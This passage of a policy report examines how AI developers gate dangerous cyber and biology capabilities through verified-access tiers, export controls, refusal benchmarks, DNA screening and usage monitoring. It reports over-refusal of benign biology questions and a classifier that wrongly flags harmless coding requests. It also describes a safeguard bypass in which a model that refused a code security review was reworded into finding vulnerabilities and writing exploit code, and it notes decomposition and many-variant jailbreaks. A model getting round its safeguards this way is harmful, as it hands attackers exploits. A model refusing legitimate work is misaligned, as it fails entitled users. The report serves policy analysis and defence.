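Anthropic's three tiers, by contrast, all include future models as well as current ones, so members need not reapply when a new model is released. The safeguards at each tier must then be strong enough for the more capable model, which makes the defence rely more on judging content.

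### The customers of a verified firm

Many defenders will use AI through a security company's product without dealing with the model's developer. The developer may have examined the company thoroughly, but it knows nothing about the company's customers. If those customers can type their own prompts, one approved account gives all of them access to the model, as happened with the reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application. If the developer verifies every customer instead, the verification queue grows with the product's sales.

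One answer is to forbid such products, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do in their verification programmes. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate OpenAI partner programme, which supplies the company's cyber models to security companies for their products and services. By early September the partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. Anthropic's alternative is to limit customers to finished work or a product they cannot steer, which allows one approval to serve thousands of customers.

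A code-scanning product can be misused even if customers never write prompts. Someone who has stolen code could submit it for scanning and receive a list of its unrepaired flaws. To prevent this, the security company would have to check that each customer owns the code or has permission to test it. The difficult judgement about purpose would then pass from the AI developer to a company that earns money from each new customer.

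The product also makes monitoring harder, because hundreds of customers may look like a single user to the developer. A record like *Magnet*'s could then fill up with parts of an attack requested by unrelated, honest customers, and a real attacker among them would be hard to pick out. The firm could give the developer a separate label for each customer, but this would somewhat reduce the customers' privacy.

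### Which limit comes first

In cybersecurity, the capacity to review applicants seems to be the first limit on access-based gating. Demand is large, the strictest tiers already have a backlog, and each stronger model can increase the number of people who need a stricter review. Wrongful blocks in long tasks add to the queue because they most often interrupt people who have a reason to apply. More reviewers would help, as would products that provide security fixes without giving customers access to the model.

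In biology, access-based gating is probably limited more by the evidence available about applicants than by the number of reviewers. Far fewer laboratories than software teams are likely to need the restricted capabilities, so a developer could spend days on each application. But the possible harm is so great that the developer can let very few malicious applicants through, and a real scientist at a legitimate institute may still be working on a weapon, perhaps without knowing it. Additional reviewers would have only the same certificates and project descriptions to judge from.

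## Who gains and who loses when capability is reserved for vetted users?

When more people want a restricted capability than a developer can review, the order of approval determines who gets the strongest tools first. Even if vetting kept out every attacker, approved users would have an advantage over honest people still waiting. Some critics fear that most of this advantage goes to organisations that were already powerful, and that it grows with each new model.

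### The concentration argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A few companies own the strongest models, so they decide who may use them and for what.
2. They mostly choose organisations that are large, well connected and easy to check.
3. Those organisations secure their products sooner, learn to use the tools and build a track record, which puts them first in line for the next model.

Project Glasswing is the obvious example. Anthropic chose the members itself and did not publish a complete list, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* pointed out in April 2026. The launch partners Nolan named included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

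The evidence that the advantage compounds is less direct. When Anthropic reorganised its verification programme in October, Glasswing's members moved into the top tier without a new approval. A testing firm can also qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, and a firm that already has a strong bug-finding model will earn such credits more easily. This evidence doesn't show how large the advantage is. Measuring it would require comparing Glasswing's members with similar companies that Anthropic left out.

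A partner's advantage also spreads to its customers. A hospital that isn't part of Glasswing, for example, still receives Microsoft's patches. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that defenders in general benefit when the partners' systems become safer, because so many people use them.

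IAPS proposed something similar to Glasswing a year before Glasswing existed. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It recommends that developers spread lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible, control who gets medium-risk ones while giving certain defenders priority, and reserve the strictest approach for the highest-risk ones.

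Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the 2025 paper's co-authors, still support managed access in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), but they concede that it delays useful models, makes developers' claims harder to verify and "draws a sharp line between the AI haves and have-nots". They describe Glasswing's first members as heavily weighted towards large American firms. Their main complaint is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

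The R Street Institute, another American think tank, is more sceptical of tiered access to the leading tools. It argues that there are better strategies, and that AI has not changed the basic task of finding and patching flaws before attackers exploit them. However, the restricted models are unusually good at finding flaws, so it still matters who has them.

### Who is left out

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect critical infrastructure in the United States, was not part of Glasswing in April. Citing Axios, Tech Brew reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was already using it. The outsiders who got in through a contractor's access therefore had the model before CISA did. The White House was reportedly working on access for more agencies. Tech Brew's report covers only one month and gives no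 reason for the omission, but it shows that an organisation's importance to public safety did not guarantee it access.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators generally seemed less involved than technology companies. They also point to software that the US government develops for its own use. Nobody in Glasswing was responsible for finding or fixing flaws in this software, because the programme's partners work on commercial and open-source code.

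Hospitals, water companies and port authorities often run old systems with few security staff. Approval alone would do little for them, because the models are expensive and they need staff to act on the results. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. The security executive Alex Stamos said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*) that Palo Alto Networks had reportedly spent about a million dollars on having Mythos search its code. Large companies would therefore have an advantage even if Anthropic let anyone use the model.

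The entry requirements often hinder independent researchers and small testing firms more than the price does. Many open-source maintainers receive reports of flaws found by a model that they cannot use themselves.

Access also varies by country. By June, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, the European Union had been offered access, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the rest of the world remained excluded from these capabilities, which raised concerns about a global gap.

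Scientists face a similar problem when a developer does not recognise their institution or their country's certificates. Some will use another model, as the researcher working on a Lassa vaccine did. Governments can do the same on a larger scale. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It predicts that tighter restrictions will make developing economies more reluctant to rely on American models. If so, American developers would also lose the chance to monitor those users for misuse.

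### What a head start achieves

The case for temporary exclusivity is that it lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them with similar tools. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time but is useful only if they use it to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Gating gives vetted users only a short lead. Ee and Kraprayoon cite past trends that put open-weight models about eight months behind the best closed ones, while Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has comparable cyber models or will have them in slightly less than a year. If the eight-month gap holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in about December 2026.

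The 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 are the best example of a head start that worked. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* notes that earlier work with Opus 4.6, a generally available model, had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. This is not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But the restricted model probably made a real difference, and everyone who updated Firefox benefited.

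Anthropic says that, among other partners, Palo Alto Networks shipped one release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Glasswing's partners found 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but that figure is less informative because it counts discoveries, not repairs.

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, and there the repairs have gone more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these flaws, and a message on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserves its figures from May:

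| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Many of these reports may be recent, and careful repairs take time. The 629 patches protect only the people who install them.

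VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has checked the dashboard against the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that about five months into Glasswing, the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger listed another 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 9% of the reported flaws. Neither the ledger nor the dashboard includes flaws that partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products.

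Garrity also questions how serious the flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Only one of the five findings reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was confirmed as a vulnerability. Still, Garrity considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

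Human capacity to review and report flaws is the bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review, sometimes at their request. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity.

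One private company therefore knows about many unrepaired flaws in widely used software. That knowledge is a form of concentrated power, and it would be dangerous if someone stole the list of flaws. Delays in reporting also waste effort. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another organisation, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

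Exclusive access has so far worked best for organisations that own the code and can pay engineers to fix it. A longer head start would do little for overworked volunteers, and wider access to the model could make matters worse by sending them more reports. Volunteers need people who can check the findings and write tested patches.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its models. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and one of the companies that host its models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the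 researchers asked it to fix the code. It identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

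The letter referred to technologies essential to national security but gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks later wrote on X that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic disputed this account and maintained that the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. The Next Web also cites a Semafor report that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos. That concern would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the Amazon findings did not concern.

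Two days after the order, Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatures by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and eventually nearly 150. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, the signatories made several arguments for lifting the order:

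- Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and many of the signatories use other models for this work every day.
- A model has to recognise insecure code in order to write secure code, so this ability should not count as offensive.
- GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce what Amazon had found.
- Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so the order took the best tools from defenders while their adversaries kept advancing.

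Not all the signatories wanted AI regulation. They asked that, if the government did regulate models, it rely on scientific evaluations, make the rules democratically, enforce them openly with time to correct problems, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

Stamos compared the order with the US aviation regulator grounding a Boeing plane. In that case, Hendrix quotes him as saying, the company knows why the plane was grounded and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos suggested that government officials either had overreacted to something they did not fully understand or were punishing a company they disliked.

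Some people who work in security criticised the letter. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, found its statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders would still lack Mythos if the government gave way, because Glasswing was so exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Korman's objection about access applies only to the request to restore Mythos 5, which would help a select group. Restoring Fable 5 would help anyone who could pay for it.

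Later tests supported the signatories' technical claim. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes the result easier to check.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

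The government gained more influence over access from the episode. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about serious bypasses. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers.

### Encryption controls and closed decisions

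Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the government's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He compares the episode with the 1990s dispute over encryption. Early in that decade, US rules treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export, so people could use products at home that they could not share abroad. The Clinton administration loosened many of these controls later in the decade.

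Banks and software suppliers connect their systems across borders, so an attacker can reach an American company through a less secure foreign partner. Swire therefore argues that the United States harms its own security when it keeps the best defensive tools from its allies' critical infrastructure.

The comparison is weaker for the technology itself. Encryption mainly protects information, whereas Mythos 5 can write working exploits, so the government had more reason to worry about hostile users. A hosted model is also much easier to control. Nobody can recall encryption software that people abroad have already copied, but Anthropic switched off both models within hours. A government may be more willing to issue an order that takes effect so quickly.

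Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, worried that the order would discourage people from relying on American companies and that Chinese companies would replace them. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. A month later, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models.

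RUSI sees the directive as part of a longer trend it calls securitisation, in which governments treat an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. It describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics to national security. Ten days before the directive, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview certain models before anyone else outside the developer. The threshold for which models are covered is classified. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under powers published in the EU AI Act.

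RUSI's commentary accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials and that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts. It objects to secret criteria and to bargains that each company strikes alone, since a company that has fallen out with the government has little power to refuse the government's demands.

Decisions about access were not very open before June either. OpenAI decided on its own to release GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic selected Glasswing's first members without a public process. The decisions largely moved from companies to officials who also worked in private. The concern remains serious because a government can force every developer to comply, while a company controls only its own models. Officials now also regularly help choose users through joint reviews of applications for Anthropic's top cyber tier.

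### Content rules concentrate power too

Anthropic's dispute with a government over who could use Fable 5 ended partly with a new content rule. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the dispute changed the answers that programmers worldwide received.

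A content rule is fairer than Glasswing in one respect, because it does not create a privileged group of customers. But the developer still decides what counts as dangerous on behalf of hundreds of millions of people. Unlike an applicant to a verification programme, a user who disagrees cannot earn an exemption by presenting evidence. The developer also keeps the unrestricted model for itself under either method. Only open-weight release takes the decision about what is dangerous away from the developer, and then nobody can restrict how attackers use the model.

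Political pressure can also change content rules for everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that experts fear companies might remove abilities defenders rely on if the government cracks down on models for finding vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's admission about the new classifier suggests that she was at least partly right.

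### Possible remedies

Published criteria would let outsiders see whom a developer favours. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements for its cyber tiers, which is an improvement on Glasswing's private selection. Published rules also help impostors prepare, though less when the required evidence is hard to fake. A published rule can still be unfair, as when Anthropic's requirement to employ two certified testers excludes a tester who works alone.

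An appeal would help people the developer rejected by mistake. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of the Blue members who lost access because of the company's technical error says they reapplied as instructed and then failed the new check. Support staff could not restore the earlier approval.

An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can see the reasons for a decision and change it. Developers hesitate to explain rejections because fraudsters would learn from the explanations, but an independent reviewer could examine the reasons in confidence. Appeals suit access decisions better than content decisions because nobody can hold a hearing for every blocked request. Developers could instead let outsiders examine samples of blocked requests and recommend changes to the content rules.

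Outside vetting would take the choice of users away from companies that profit from it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to identify priority defenders and negotiate access for them, because it has classified intelligence about threats and knows which systems its agencies depend on. The June episode shows the risk of giving one government that role. Axios reported that during the dispute, the administration portrayed an outside researcher who had helped Anthropic assess Amazon's concerns as a "radical Democrat".

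It might be safer for an independent professional body to vet users. Several developers could accept its approval, which would spare small firms repeated applications and let foreign institutions qualify through a local branch. But if the body wrongly rejected someone, that person could lose access to every major model. It would need an appeals process, and developers should remain free to approve people it had turned down.

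None of these reforms would give a poor hospital the staff to use a model. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside such organisations, and mention a US government programme investing more than $40 million in automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals. Such support addresses inequality more directly than a fairer application process does, but when a company pays for it, the company still chooses who benefits.

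An expiry date on exclusive access would hold developers to the claim that it is temporary. A developer might reserve a cyber capability for six months, then have to open it more widely or publish evidence for an extension, such as how many flaws remain unpatched and whether open-weight models have caught up. A fixed date with no extension would be risky, because seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only a small share of the open-source flaws.

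Expiry dates would not stop the same organisations from being first every time. A developer could open one model on schedule and give the next, stronger one to the same partners. To prevent that, it would have to reopen the selection for each generation and reserve some places for newcomers. In biology, any expiry date is harder to justify, because defences take much longer to prepare and the capability may be just as dangerous when the period ends.

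## How can content judgement and verified access be combined?

A developer can decide how far to trust a user after seeing how risky the request is. Irregular's guide *Navigating Dual-Use* lists five possible responses to a risky request, and each depends on different information.

| Response | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Allow | The request |
| Allow and monitor | The request, and records that link it to the user's other requests |
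| Allow after verification | The request, and evidence from outside the conversation, from a phone number to a full identity check |
| Refuse and monitor | The request, and the same linked records |
| Refuse | The request |

Monitoring lets the developer grant access provisionally, review how the person uses the model and withdraw access later if necessary. It also helps to monitor refused requests, because someone who keeps rewording a forbidden question may be looking for a way around the refusal.

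Irregular suggests several clues for choosing between the responses. The request itself may look harmful. For example, a request to encrypt most of a computer's files in a non-standard way suggests ransomware. The user's history also matters, since a new account that immediately asks for advanced exploits is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive work. But a patient attacker can build up such a record, or steal an account that has one.

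Irregular most firmly recommends requiring verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity. Many people need the basic techniques, and an attacker can easily find them elsewhere. Expert techniques are harder to find, and most people who need them work for known organisations that can pass a check.

### Three sets of biology questions

Wybitul's proposal depends on experts sorting sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, have done much of that sorting for biology. Most of them work at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and their benchmark contains 542 prompts in three sets:

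| Set | Typical contents | Prompts | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade DNA screening | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and basic facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

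Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. Language models then looked for gaps in coverage, which the experts filled with more prompts. They varied the prompts' tone, length and detail, and sometimes left out the pathogen's name, so that a model could not succeed by reacting to alarming words. Ten of the 24 themes in the Related Biology set are deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous material.

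Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks. Three smaller models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. A general answer that left out the requested information counted as a refusal, so the safe completions described earlier would often count as refusals too.

The table shows some of the results. "Restricted" combines the first two sets. Four of the models were retested on July 2, 2026.

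| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Same, in July | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B (the strictest open-weight model) | 47.1% | – | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 2% or less |
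| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | About 2% or less |

The strictest models also refused more benign questions than the others, mainly those close to the boundary. Claude models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter between the two runs, while its refusals of benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all its refusals in the second run came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in the first. A developer can therefore sometimes block more of the dangerous requests without refusing many more ordinary biology questions. These changes also show that published refusal rates can quickly go out of date.

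The headline rate is a poor guide to how well a model would serve verified scientists. A system that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every Biomedical DURC prompt would do what Marshall and colleagues recommend for those users, but it would score only 63%. The score also doesn't reflect whether the answers are correct, so it measures how willing a model is to answer, not how much it would help an attacker.

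Nearly all the models had a gap in their refusals on the same theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify publicly. Most models answered every question about it, and it accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered. An attacker could also choose a permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

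Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove Catastrophe Avoidance material from the training data and refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers who test whether the removal worked. Scientists whom the developer had verified would get answers about Biomedical DURC if their institution oversaw the work. Even then, the developer could keep restrictions on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. Everything in Related Biology would be open to all users.

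This fits the earlier decision rule, under which a check changes the right answer only when the stakes are in a middle range. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the usual weaknesses of credentials and add that institutions vary in how well they supervise research. They also note that nobody had systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI and biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which began that September, is an early attempt.

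### What DNA suppliers already do

Companies that make DNA to order have combined content judgement with verified access for years. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

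Suppliers of synthetic DNA check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the US government's 2024 framework, the result determined how closely the supplier had to check the customer. Suppliers assessed every customer's identity, but generally had to verify that the customer was legitimate only if the order contained a sequence of concern (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

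The sequence check can flag a dangerous order from anyone, including someone using a trusted customer's stolen account. It can't tell a vaccine laboratory from an attacker, so the supplier also needs the customer check. If the sequence check flags an order from a reputable laboratory, the supplier can fill it once it is satisfied that the customer is legitimate. If an unknown buyer orders a harmless sequence, the identity check is enough. Both checks would probably fail against an insider like Bruce Ivins.

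Tests of the screening software have been fairly encouraging. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a test of four tools on harmful proteins that AI had redesigned and the testers had then split into short fragments. Two tools detected the fragments reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. The test is little evidence of how well suppliers vet customers. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Those targets suggest that the industry has not yet reached these levels.

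On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the old rules relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied, but under the new rules the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

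The policy's main gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen orders (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Some DNA manufacturers signed it too.

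*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers, the physical equivalent of a decomposition attack. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. By January 2026 the European Commission had included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology proposal, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

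#### Where the comparison fails

A DNA order is a physical shipment with a fixed sequence and a delivery address. The supplier can hold the order for days while making enquiries, and a rejected customer never receives the material. An AI model usually answers within seconds, and the user can copy the answer to any number of people. The same dangerous idea can also be expressed in thousands of ways, so an AI developer has no fixed sequence to check against a list.

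Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, are a closer analogy to open-weight models. The new policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only to new machines, while many older ones are already in use. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models, because users can rewrite the software that blocks unauthorised requests.

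DNA screening is therefore more useful to AI developers as a second barrier than as a template. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a permissive model may still need to buy the material, and a supplier can refuse to sell it.

### Monitoring after approval, and who keeps the logs

A developer that gives verified users more help needs to check what they do with it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering most business customers the option of having no data kept when they use its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days, or longer if its systems flag them or the law requires it. One reason is that some jailbreaks use hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, a pattern the system can detect only by comparing them.

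Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. But many banks, hospitals and law firms have promised their clients that no outsider will see certain information, and a reviewer who opens a wrongly flagged conversation could see privileged legal advice.

Both large developers have responded with systems that monitor for patterns without giving the developers' staff access to the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse or signs of stolen credentials, and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Enterprise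 Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The warnings, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also uses customer-controlled storage, or storage at OpenAI that only the customer can unlock. The main difference is who learns about a problem. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns the category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share the conversation as part of an appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and legal reporting.

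Anthropic's arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, for example of a thief with a stolen API key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a separate signal to its own staff. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened, but it might have to decide whether to cut off a customer without seeing the evidence. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

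According to its developer documentation, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention on particular models from a specific customer, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged conversations and have people read them.

Customer-held logs favour large organisations, which have the cloud accounts and security staff to maintain them. An independent researcher in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has to let Anthropic keep the data. Independent researchers, who have less bargaining power, may therefore give up more privacy than large organisations do.

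### One request from three users

Suppose a user finds a suspicious program on a work computer and sends it to a model. The user asks the model to explain what the program does, untangle its disguised code, write rules for detecting other copies, and build a working variant to test the company's defences. A combined system could use Irregular's responses and Anthropic's access tiers like this:

| Part of the request | Anonymous user | Verified individual with Defense Access | Approved red team |
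|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the program and how to contain it | Allow and monitor | Allow and monitor | Allow and monitor |
| Untangle all the code and write detection rules | Give a partial answer or use a weaker model | Allow and monitor | Allow and monitor |
| Build a working variant | Refuse and monitor | Refuse, and name the tier required | Allow and monitor |
| Later, release the variant on other people's systems without permission | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

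The system judges the content first, because it has to separate the explanation from the working variant before it can apply the user's permissions. Irregular's five-dimension framework could help with this, since it rates how much each part would contribute to an attack. The user's credentials affect the decision only in the two middle rows of the table.

The anonymous user might be the manager of a small clinic under attack, or a criminal who has obtained someone else's malware and wants to reuse it. Explaining the malware and how to contain it would help the clinic a great deal but the criminal only a little. The clinic would still get less than it needs, and it may not have time to apply for access.

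The verified individual gets the full analysis because Defense Access includes malware analysis. If a thief takes over the account and starts asking how to spread the program, the text of the request and the sudden change from the owner's usual work may both reveal the theft. The red team also gets the variant because its tier includes developing offensive tools. Its approval covers only its own organisation's systems by default, so the developer still has to watch for signs that the team is targeting another organisation's.

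### Choices that experts cannot settle

Even if a developer built all of this well, people would still disagree about what to allow and for whom. Virologists can estimate how dangerous a method is, but they have no special authority to decide how much vaccine research society should give up to make an attack less likely.

It also matters who draws up the categories. NIST will maintain the American list of DNA sequences of concern, so a public body is responsible for it. Hopkins warns, though, that the industry could capture the regulator. BioTIER's experts worked with several research organisations and received some of their funding from AI companies, though they say funders had no role in the content. For AI models, each developer currently sets its own categories and can change them quickly.

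People also disagree about how much to publish about which requests are refused. Marshall and colleagues run a public tracker of refusal rates because they want developers to compete on safety without refusing harmless questions. For DNA orders, Monrad and colleagues instead want enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which supplier would fill an order. Secrecy is probably less effective for AI, since an attacker can try several models in an afternoon at almost no cost.

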